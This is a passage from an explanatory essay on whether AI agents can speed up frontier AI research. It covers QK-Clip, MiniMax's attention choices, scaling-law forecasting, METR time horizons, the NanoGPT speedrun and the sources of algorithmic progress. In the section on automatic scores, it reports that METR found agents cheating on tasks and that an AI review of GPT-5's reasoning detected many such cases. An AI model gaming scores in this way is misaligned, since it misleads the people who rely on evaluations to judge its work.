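Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, checks the largest logit S after each training step. If S is above 100, the basic version multiplies both the query weights and the key weights by √(100/S). For example, if S is 400, both are halved, so their product falls to a quarter and the logit returns to 100. At first, QK-Clip shrank the weights of all the attention heads in a layer (the parts that calculate attention separately), although only a few heads had the problem. The final version adjusts each head individually.

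In Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, some attention heads began to produce logits above 100 after about 7,000 of the 220,000 training steps. After 70,000 steps, all heads had fallen below 100 and QK-Clip stopped acting. Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any jumps in the loss.

It took a much larger run to reveal this fault, but small experiments helped with the solution. The team capped logits at values as low as 30 in small models and saw no substantial change in performance. Once the engineers knew they had to control the logits, writing the code and checking that it did no harm were fairly short tasks with clear results.

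Muon's savings also depend on the software and the chips. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to luck, because two common software packages happened to store the optimizer's data in a way that suited Muon, which later versions don't do. Kimi K2's design also kept most matrices small. For a 405-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights for every token, *Dion* (2025) estimated that Muon's extra computation would exceed the 0.5 percent that theory suggested, because chips would repeat one another's work, which a test on one chip can't measure.

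### MiniMax's return to full attention

Full attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. In an earlier model, the Chinese AI company MiniMax had used a hybrid that needed less computation because only some of its layers used full attention. It went back to full attention for its M2 model in 2025.

In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explains the choice. The company's small hybrid models had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several facts or steps. The team devised new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But they didn't know whether those tests would still predict real performance at an even larger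 scale, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses they hadn't thought to test. Sun concludes that "discovering the real problems is often far harder than solving them."

MiniMax doesn't give scores for the small and large hybrids, so its account is weaker evidence than a published comparison across sizes. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) does give figures for models built to M2's design with sliding-window attention, another lower-compute variant, in which some layers attend only to nearby tokens.

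| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Retrieval from 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Same retrieval task, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation learned from the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |

Both models are the same size, so the gap here depends on the length and type of task. A small model might have shown the same gap if it could handle such long texts. Some apparent failures to scale may therefore come from not running the right tests on small models. The comparison also puts sliding windows at a disadvantage, because MiniMax added them to a model already trained with full attention. Sun thinks important attention patterns form early and later training can hardly change them.

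Frontier open models have since adopted attention methods that need less computation. MiniMax uses a new sparse attention method in M3, a 2026 model with about 428 billion parameters. It reports that the method preserves quality while cutting the computation per token to a twentieth of M2's for million-token texts. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that also uses a form of attention that needs less computation. The 2025 decision was right about the variants MiniMax had then, but a company that treated it as a permanent result about all such methods would have missed a large reduction in computation.

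### Predicting large runs from small ones

Researchers have developed tools to make small experiments more informative. A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to compute, model size or the amount of training text. In its simplest form it is

L(C) = L∞ + α × C^(−γ)

where L∞ is the floor and γ sets how fast the loss falls. A team fits the formula to several small runs and extends the curve. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss from runs that used the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It could also predict performance on a set of programming problems, but some abilities remained hard to predict.

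The best values for hyperparameters such as the learning rate normally change as a network gets wider. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang and colleagues rescaled the starting weights and learning rates with width so that the best settings stayed nearly the same. They tuned a 40-million-parameter model, transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion parameters, and beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. Tuning took 7 percent as much compute as the full training run.

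Moonshot also relied on small experiments to design Kimi K2. In one set, doubling the number of attention heads reduced the loss by only 0.5 to 1.2 percent. The extra heads would have raised the computation needed to run the model on long texts by 83 percent, so Moonshot left them out. By a standard estimate, K2's training used over 3,000 times as much compute as the largest run in that set. K2's success doesn't prove that the choice was the best one, but Moonshot's use of small experiments to design a trillion-parameter model suggests that their results can inform decisions about much larger models.

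In *ArchSpace*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two designs at five compute budgets and fitted scaling laws to the results. They then used those laws to predict the loss of four runs with up to about ten times the largest of the five budgets. Every prediction was within 0.5 percent of the measured loss.

They then trained a one-billion-parameter model on far more text for its size, about 130 tokens per parameter instead of 10, with a slightly different schedule. The same formula overestimated the loss in all eleven runs, by about 1 percent on average. The eleven measured losses were also within 1 percent of each other, and the settings with the lowest predicted loss had the highest measured loss. The best learning rate was about 3.6 times the recommended one. So a formula can predict loss quite accurately and still be useless for choosing between settings whose losses are this close.

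Other predictions fail because researchers don't tune the small models well enough. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 16, they couldn't estimate the law reliably, but with 256, the fitted law accurately predicted the loss of a 268-million-parameter model. Small models are more sensitive to their settings than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

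*Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) found that a published formula for the learning rate and batch size gave values that were too high for models below 59 million parameters. An agent that applied such a formula to a small model without checking it could reject a good idea because the settings were wrong.

Lourie and colleagues used their approach to revisit whether a Transformer should normalize its internal numbers before or after each layer's main calculation. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on "before", whose advantage is greatest in deeper networks. The new experiment reached the same answer with about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. But when the team let each design have its own floor, "after" was predicted to win at sizes far beyond those they had tested. When they assumed a common floor, "before" stayed ahead.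 Even with well over a thousand training runs, the choice required some judgment, and they favored "before" partly because "after" had been harder to tune at every stage.

Predictions from small runs are most reliable for quantities that change smoothly, such as loss, when the small and large runs use the same data, well-tuned settings and a similar amount of text per parameter. They are less reliable for particular abilities. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39 percent of tasks scaled predictably. They also exclude research on training data from their method, because models trained on different data may have equal loss but not equal ability. This rules out a lot of everyday research, including tests of text filters. Fitting a smooth curve to small models also would not have revealed Moonshot's problem with its logits.

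### Ten times as many small experiments

Some skeptics argue that even ten times as many small experiments would hardly speed up AI research, because techniques that work in small models often fail in large ones, and vice versa. They say the most useful information comes from large runs, which depend on compute and on senior researchers' skill in choosing what to try. They also argue that companies have no idle chips for the extra experiments, and would already have hired more engineers if engineers' time were the obstacle.

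The claim about small models is too strong. Muon kept its advantage at scale once Moonshot had corrected the optimizer, and the scaling laws in *ArchSpace* held over a tenfold increase in compute. Extra runs, which agents are well suited to doing, can also make each result more trustworthy. In the example of the crossing curves, averaging ten times as many runs would cut the random error to about a third. The estimated crossing would then lie between about 70 and 820 times the compute, whereas the current estimate ranges from 26 times the compute to a point so high that the curves would in practice never cross.

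Compute is a weaker objection to running more of the smallest tests. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million parameters. If the smallest tests take up 1 percent of a company's experiment compute, running ten times as many would take another 9 percent. The objection is much stronger for intermediate sizes, where a tenfold increase could exceed the company's entire compute budget for experiments.

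When compute for larger tests is limited, the company gains more by using extra small experiments to screen ideas more carefully than by using them to screen more ideas. Suppose 10 of every 100 ideas help at scale, and a small test passes 80 percent of the good ideas and 10 percent of the bad ones. Of 100 ideas, 8 good and 9 bad ones pass, and the company has enough compute to test those 17 in larger models. If agents supply 1,000 ideas, 170 pass, but the company can still test only 17, of which about 8 will be good, the same as before. If agents instead make the small test more careful, so that only 1 percent of bad ideas pass, about 15 of the 17 larger tests will go to good ideas.

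Repeating the small test helps only if the bad ideas passed by chance or because of poor tuning. If they work in small models but fail in large ones, repeating the test will give a more precise result that is still misleading about large models. The company then needs tests at several sizes, or someone who can guess which gains will carry over to large models.

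## Accumulated context and judgment without quick feedback

Researchers who can guess which gains will carry over to large models often rely on knowledge that isn't in any task description. Someone who has spent a year on a project may remember that the team dropped a promising method because of a bug, or that a strange-looking setting prevents a fault on one type of chip. After watching many training runs, they may also be able to tell whether a sudden bump in the error is harmless. If frontier AI research depends heavily on this context, and on judgment that no automatic score measures, agents could do every benchmark-sized task well and still make poor decisions in a real project.

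METR has a rough measurement of how much context speeds up work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR once compared how long outside contractors and its own engineers took to resolve issues in METR's codebase. The engineers, who maintained the code, were 5 to 18 times faster, so work that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take a maintainer between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. The figures come from a single codebase, and the gap should be smaller on benchmark tasks, which METR designs to need little background. Still, METR advises treating a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

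### Missing information and missing skill

Part of the maintainers' advantage is information that documents can supply. Suppose the error in a training run jumps after 40,000 steps. A newcomer might find in a log that the same thing happened last year when a corrupt file got into the data, and would then know what to check. But if no earlier case matches, someone has to decide whether to suspect the data, the chips or the learning rate. That takes skill, which people usually acquire from many other runs and couldn't get from this project's records.

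A company could test whether an agent is failing from lack of skill or missing context by giving the same records to the agent and to an experienced researcher from outside the project. If only the agent does badly, it lacks skill. If both do badly, the records probably leave out something the team knows.

Missing skill is harder to fix because, as Paleka argued, evidence that a research idea was good is sparse and arrives late. If a company finishes 500 research projects a year, a model could learn to choose projects from only 500 outcomes, each of which also depends on luck and execution. The same company can collect 500 results from automatically tested coding tasks in an afternoon.

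Progress may therefore be uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

Paleka suggests in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* that AI companies could also record what their own researchers do at the keyboard and train models to imitate it. This might teach a model habits that nobody has written down. But a recording would show that a researcher stopped a run, but not what they noticed or which explanations they ruled out. The recordings would also include bad decisions, and it may take months to learn which ones were bad.

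### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026, METR's existing tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with that task set.

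Longer tasks are expensive to add to a benchmark because people have to do them too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

METR's November update added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year. The figure of up to 27 hours applies to the new tasks with checkable answers. Models were also improving on the tasks that are hard to score, but from a much weaker starting point.

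In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Accounts of the result differ. The least favorable, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) takes from MIT Technology Review, is that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models judged the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

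Designing evaluations is a normal part of frontier AI research, so weak performance at it is direct evidence of a gap. The cause is less clear. To design a test that METR would want to use, a model has to know which tests METR already has, which ones disappointed its staff and what they hope to learn next, so better briefing might help a lot. An argument in philosophy needs much less private background, so the lower scores in philosophy look more like missing skill, although philosophy is further from AI research.

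*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a kind of judgment that researchers use when they decide what to work on. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals, selected partly because the scorers felt strongly confident. Human researchers agree with the preferred choice in an estimated 77 percent of pairs, compared with 60 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 50 percent for guessing.

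With only 92 pairs, a model's score has a standard error of about five percentage points, so Fable 5 was clearly behind the researchers and may have been only slightly better than chance. But the test measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which proposal would produce the more useful result, so a model with unusual but good taste would score badly.

### Automatic scores and human review

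METR had found a related gap in 2025. Agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored the same work. An automatic test checks only what its author thought to check. For example, a maintainer would reject code that passes every test but duplicates an existing function, ignores the team's conventions or is too tangled to work on. Many of these requirements are unwritten, so part of the gap comes from context the agents lack.

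Automatic scores can also fail to measure what they are supposed to. When METR expanded its task set, it also removed 15 tasks and updated 53. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that these changes generally dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors or tasks that agents could easily cheat on. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating.

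METR now has several people check suspicious runs for cheating and correct the scores where necessary. These reviewers don't assess whether a team would accept the work, so even an accurate published horizon can overstate how much of the output is usable.

Agents have become far more capable since the 2025 comparison, so many of the faults that reviewers noticed then may be rarer now. But a gap with human standards remains. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, including the two models at the top of its general index of AI capabilities. This is better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is for frontier research, because Epoch AI doesn't build frontier models and a model can miss an employee standard narrowly or by a lot.

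### Whether the tasks are too tidy

Witkin argues that time horizons provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers, because the tasks used to measure them are so unlike real work. METR's original paper on time horizons had already listed five differences, and a frontier training run is messier than those tasks in all five ways.

| METR's original tasks | A frontier training run |
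|---|---|
| A program scores the result | People have to interpret many of the results |
| No other agents are involved | Several teams change the same system |
| Resources are rarely tight | Projects compete for chips |
| Single mistakes rarely matter much | One mistake can waste weeks of computing |
| Nothing changes unless the agent acts | Chips fail and colleagues update the code |

METR also rated its tasks on 16 "messiness factors". No model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result. The figure covers models from early 2025 and earlier, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now. The trend is more informative. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's paper, notes that models improved at similar rates on messy and neat tasks, although messiness hurt AI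 more than it hurt people.

If that pattern continued, messiness would delay automation but not prevent it. An agent whose horizon on messy work was a quarter as long would be two doublings behind, or about seven months at the current rate. But even METR's messiest tasks were self-contained and automatically scored, so the pattern may not extend to a project that lasts months. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls this selection bias, because a benchmark that needs mechanical scoring will favor clear-cut tasks.

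Witkin's other main objection is that METR's human times are too long. The contractors had little background in the tasks, and METR paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. In a sample of 50 recordings, the contractors spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they often spent between 25 and 75 percent of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A horizon based on these times overstates how much expert labor an agent replaces.

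A common reply is that such errors change the level of the horizons but not how fast they grow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

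That reanalysis could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger contractors. If it had, the doubling time could change. Witkin raises a similar possibility, that expertise saves proportionally more time on long tasks. Suppose an expert is 5 times faster than a contractor on one-hour tasks and 18 times faster on 27-hour tasks. If an agent's horizon grew 27-fold in contractor time, from one hour to 27 hours, it would grow only 7.5-fold in expert time, from 12 minutes to 90 minutes. If the expert were 18 times faster on both, the horizon would grow at the same rate in either measure, but agents would need about 15 extra months at the current pace to reach any given horizon in expert time.

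Witkin's conclusion that "the METR graph cannot be saved" is too strong. The evidence of rapid improvement holds up under quite different assumptions, and METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different time horizons. The objection that METR's tasks are too tidy is more persuasive against using the graph to predict the automation of frontier research, because the tasks leave out the conditions that make a large project hard to join halfway through.

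### Reading the records, improving judgment and trying more

Agents can acquire context quickly, reading in minutes what would take a new employee weeks. Cotra adds that they are much cheaper and more patient than people, so a company could have them document a project far more thoroughly than a human team would. These records can replace experience only if they are accurate and include the reasons for decisions, and if agents find the relevant entry and act on it. Agents can fail at the last step even when they have the information they need. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents usually had evidence of their mistake and ignored it.

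Cotra expects good records to help with a surprisingly large class of software projects, but thinks they probably won't be enough for all of them. People work better when they have an intuitive sense of the whole project, which a list of tickets doesn't fully capture. Agents could get missing information by asking the team questions or keeping notes as they work, but if they lack the skill to form that sense of the project, longer notes won't supply it.

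Models' judgment is also improving, as shown by METR's results on hard-to-score tasks and Claude's progress at choosing the next research step on Anthropic's test. To remove the bottleneck, models would also have to improve at choosing whole projects, and they would have to predict what works, not only what experts prefer.

A company could test this by showing a model old proposals whose results the company already knows, provided the model has not seen those results in training. That would give quick feedback on decisions whose outcomes originally took months to appear. But the test would cover only the projects the company chose to run. The proposals it rejected have no results, and a model with better judgment than the company's researchers might have picked some of those.

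Agents might also make up for weak judgment by trying more ideas, as long as small experiments can reliably show which ones are good. This won't help a company choose between two designs for a frontier training run, which is too expensive to do twice.

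## Whether algorithmic progress comes from many small gains or a few large ones

Having agents try more ideas helps most if AI improves through many small changes that take few resources to test. If most progress comes from rare discoveries, agents could find hundreds of small improvements and still contribute little. The history of language models offers some evidence about which is the case, but the answer depends heavily on how researchers count.

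### How researchers measure progress

Algorithmic progress means using better methods to reach the same performance with less training compute. Many studies also count better training data. The usual measure of an innovation is its compute multiplier, which is 2 if the innovation halves the compute needed.

Gains multiply because each innovation cuts the compute that remains after the others. One that halves the compute and another that cuts it to a third together cut it to a sixth. Thirty innovations that each multiply compute efficiency by 1.05 would multiply it by 4.3 (1.05³⁰) if they all combined perfectly. If only half of them worked together, the total would be 2.1 (1.05¹⁵).

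Researchers calculate each innovation's share of total progress using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. If methods have become 100 times more efficient and one innovation contributed a factor of 10, that innovation accounts for half the progress. The other half would take about 47 innovations that each improve efficiency by 5 percent.

### The overall rate

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard test texts, and fitted a scaling law in which better methods act like a larger model and more data:

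L = A / (N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training text, Y the year and Y₀ a reference year. The rates a and b measure progress. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a + b is the rate at which the compute needed for a fixed loss falls. Ho and colleagues found that this compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

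Their result doesn't show how many innovations produced the progress. In the formula, progress depends only on the date, so one large discovery in a year can't be distinguished from twenty small ones. The researchers also tried versions in which newer methods made better use of extra compute, and these fit the data about as well.

The formula also assumes that every company has equally good methods at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho acknowledges that correcting this assumption could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. Other estimates are higher. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is now a tenfold gain per year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

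### Testing innovations one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual innovations behind this progress. They trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer choice | Compute multiplier |
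|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer's main calculation instead of after | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer instead of a simpler one | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the original kind | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Simpler normalization formula | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient at this scale, but the actual figure was only 7.9 because the gains overlapped. Adding other studies' estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the total gain to about 76-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that Ho's figure implies a total gain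 of about 22,000-fold.

Most of the missing progress appeared when they varied the size of the models. The Transformer's loss above its floor fell in proportion to C^(−0.093), where C is compute, while the LSTM's fell in proportion to C^(−0.067). The Transformer's compute multiplier therefore grows roughly as

C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. Within the experiments, it rose from 7.9 at an easy target to 29 at a harder one.

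Another gain that grows with scale comes from dividing compute better between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model and found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction and extended all their results to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations.

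| Source of progress | Compute multiplier | Share of progress (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Even the last 12 percent comes mostly from a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which the researchers took from other studies and treated as the same at every scale. Tillman disputes that the factor is constant in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, citing one study that found a multiplier of 7 at 10²² operations and another that found 20 at 10²⁰. If mixture-of-experts counts as one of the large, scale-dependent changes, the small changes account for a factor of about 1.3, or 3 percent of the total in the table.

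These shares are much less certain than they look, because the largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters and the extrapolation covers a roughly 100,000-fold increase in compute. Making the gap between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger changes the total from 3,360 to about 485 or 35,860. In either case, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress. But few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

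### The choice of starting point

The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a company that trains ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without changing the method. Compared with LSTMs, the company's models appear to become about 63 percent more efficient each year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with compute. They estimate that the same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate under that comparison is zero.

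Much of the measured progress therefore came from spending more compute on the Transformer, an idea from 2017, and needed no new discovery. Automated researchers can't repeat the switch to Transformers, so they would have to improve on today's methods. On these figures, such improvements have usually been small. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that the 2.6-fold gain from changes that don't depend on scale amounts to about 9 percent a year between 2012 and 2023.

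### What it costs to find an innovation

A large gain doesn't necessarily take much compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pre-training innovations used to develop Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each innovation, it adds up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

The original Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer gives a 352-fold gain at the 2023 training budget, which is about 300 times as large. About half of the 36 innovations needed no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half needed no more than eight H100 chips. Nine perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so testing them takes only a few steps and a negligible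 number of operations. Some of these, such as methods for dividing a model among machines, still require many chips.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, which may have used far more compute. They also don't measure how valuable each innovation was, so half of the innovations could represent much more or much less than half of the progress. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold per year. If that continues, the typical innovation in this group will need about 10²⁴ operations by 2028.

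### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public record of small gains accumulating. Contestants try to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Anyone who beats the best time publishes the code, which becomes the next contestant's starting point.

METR (2026) classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. This is a 31-fold speedup, averaging about 4.6 percent per record. Ideas that METR rated shallow or moderate, such as adjusting a setting or adapting a known method, produced about a 21-fold speedup, or 89 percent of the progress on a logarithmic scale. This is almost the reverse of Gundlach's result for the field as a whole.

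The two results are compatible. The speedrun started with a Transformer and keeps the model size and data fixed, which rules out the changes that dominate Gundlach's total. Early contestants were also catching up with published research. Techniques that contestants imported directly gave a 6.7-fold speedup, compared with 3.0 for techniques they adapted and 1.6 for those they invented. Some "shallow" changes relied on sophisticated work done elsewhere, as when one contestant gained 30 percent by switching to a new software library for attention.

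The Muon optimizer, which came from the NanoGPT speedrun's third record, later helped train Kimi K2. Most entries bring much smaller gains. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) described cutting the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds, after dozens of failed experiments. METR (2026) very roughly estimates that each further 1 percent improvement costs $2,500 in human labor.

Many of these gains seem to hold in moderately larger models. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach reports similar gains for models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though they were slightly larger in the smaller model. None of the speedrun's innovations clearly becomes more valuable as models grow, and the speedrun's founder expects some won't work in larger models at all. Measured from GPT-2's release in 2019, the speedrun's progress is about 1.6-fold per year, well below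 Ho's estimate for language models in general.

### Agents on the speedrun

In early 2025, agents had trouble repeating these steps even with instructions. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the early records into 19 tasks. An agent received the code for one record and tried to match the next. Its score was the share of the human speedup it recovered:

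(old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record)

If people had cut the time from 200 seconds to 180, an agent that reached 190 scored 50 percent. Without hints, every agent averaged 20 percent or less. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged about 40 percent with an outline of the necessary code and 46 percent when it also received written explanations.

The researchers then had this agent build on its own code instead of starting each time from the human record. It recovered about 60 percent of the first speedup, 20 percent of the second, and none of the third. When it started from the human record, it had also recovered about 60 percent of the second speedup, so most of the drop came from problems in the code it had written earlier.

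Newer agents set records of their own. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks on a track that counts training steps and mainly allows changes to the optimizer and its settings. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2 percent below the human record of 2,990. To guard against lucky runs, Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the average of eight runs with fixed random seeds beat the target by a set margin. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Prime Intellect's later comparison of 18 models, reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after 8.7 days.

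Agents have also contributed to the main speedrun. METR found four records credited to an AI system. All four were fairly shallow, but so were most recent human ones. One of these systems found that the software had been ignoring a setting for months, which every human contestant had missed. In June 2026, an AI system from the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34 (Wang, 2026).

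Agents can now accumulate small gains without a person choosing each step, at least when each run takes little compute. Prime Intellect's first experiment used about 14,000 chip-hours, or 1.4 chip-hours per run.

### Data and post-training

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, and the speedrun keeps the data fixed, so both could miss a large source of progress. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han tested this by training small models with different combinations of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0 and the newest methods gave 3.7.

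The pair estimate that changing both together gives a gain of 1.57-fold per year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would give about 44-fold. They describe the gains as mostly independent because the effects on benchmark scores are nearly additive, but the compute savings clearly overlap.

Better data looks like progress that agents could find through routine testing. Patel and Han credit the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with pointing out that automated researchers could train small models on different datasets and keep the best. But strict filtering may help small models more than large ones, which can absorb more low-quality text and need far more text in total. Tillman cites a paper's claim that with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

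Studies of pre-training also leave out most of what companies have gained from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved as much on some benchmarks as they would have with ten times the pre-training compute. That would make the method a large innovation, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of the improvement since then came from the basic idea and how much from small refinements to the training tasks and scoring.

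Companies also keep many methods private. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that progress shared across the industry improved compute efficiency 7.5-fold, while developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same capability. Some of that difference could come from hundreds of unpublished refinements, which would not appear on a list of well-known innovations.

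Even a complete list of compute savings would undervalue engineering that mainly makes larger runs possible, for example by keeping training stable or fitting a model into the available memory. Such work may save little compute on a small model, but without it a company couldn't train the large one.

### Large gains from small tasks

The size of a gain is weak evidence about the size of the tasks that produced it. The correction to Kaplan's advice is an example. Later researchers traced the error to small test models, a failure to count some of the parameters, and a warm-up period at the start of training that was the same length for every model. An agent could check each of these details in a benchmark-sized task. The Transformer is another example, since it combined several existing components and its inventors tested it with ordinary experiments.

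Routine small-scale screening of new designs would have picked out the Transformer, provided someone had thought to build it, because it was already about six times as efficient as the LSTM in Gundlach's smallest comparison. The same screening would have missed the better balance of model size and training text. By Gundlach's formula, that change saves almost no compute at 10¹⁹ operations, although it cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale.

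Tillman argues that extra compute makes scale-dependent innovations easier to discover. Today, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM, so recognizing the Transformer's value would take much less judgment than it did in 2017. If that holds for future innovations, a company with growing compute could partly make up for its agents' weak research judgment by running larger tests.

A company with fixed compute would have a harder time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only up to a ceiling set by training compute. Agents could then keep finding better methods for large models, but the company would need more chips to produce a much more capable one. The paper suggests that agents might instead look for ways to get more from small training runs, as academic researchers with little compute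 already do.

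## How major deep learning advances were produced

Papers and participants' recollections partly show how people found six advances that led to today's models: AlexNet, residual networks, the Transformer, GPT-3, instruction tuning and reasoning models. The compute that an advance saves doesn't show this. For each advance, it helps to know whether the starting idea was new, which parts someone could have tested and scored within hours, how much of the work was engineering and integration, and who committed large resources and on what evidence.

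### AlexNet

AlexNet is the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. *Deep Residual Learning* (He, 2016) charts the winners' error rates, meaning the share of photos whose correct label was not among the program's top five guesses. The winning error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 25.8 percent in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16.4 percent in 2012.

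AlexNet's main ingredients already existed. Hsu (2025) recounts in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that Yann LeCun had used the same general type of network to read handwritten numbers decades earlier. In 2011 a Swiss lab won four image contests with DanNet, a network that ran on graphics chips (GPUs), but those contests used smaller datasets and did little to change the field.

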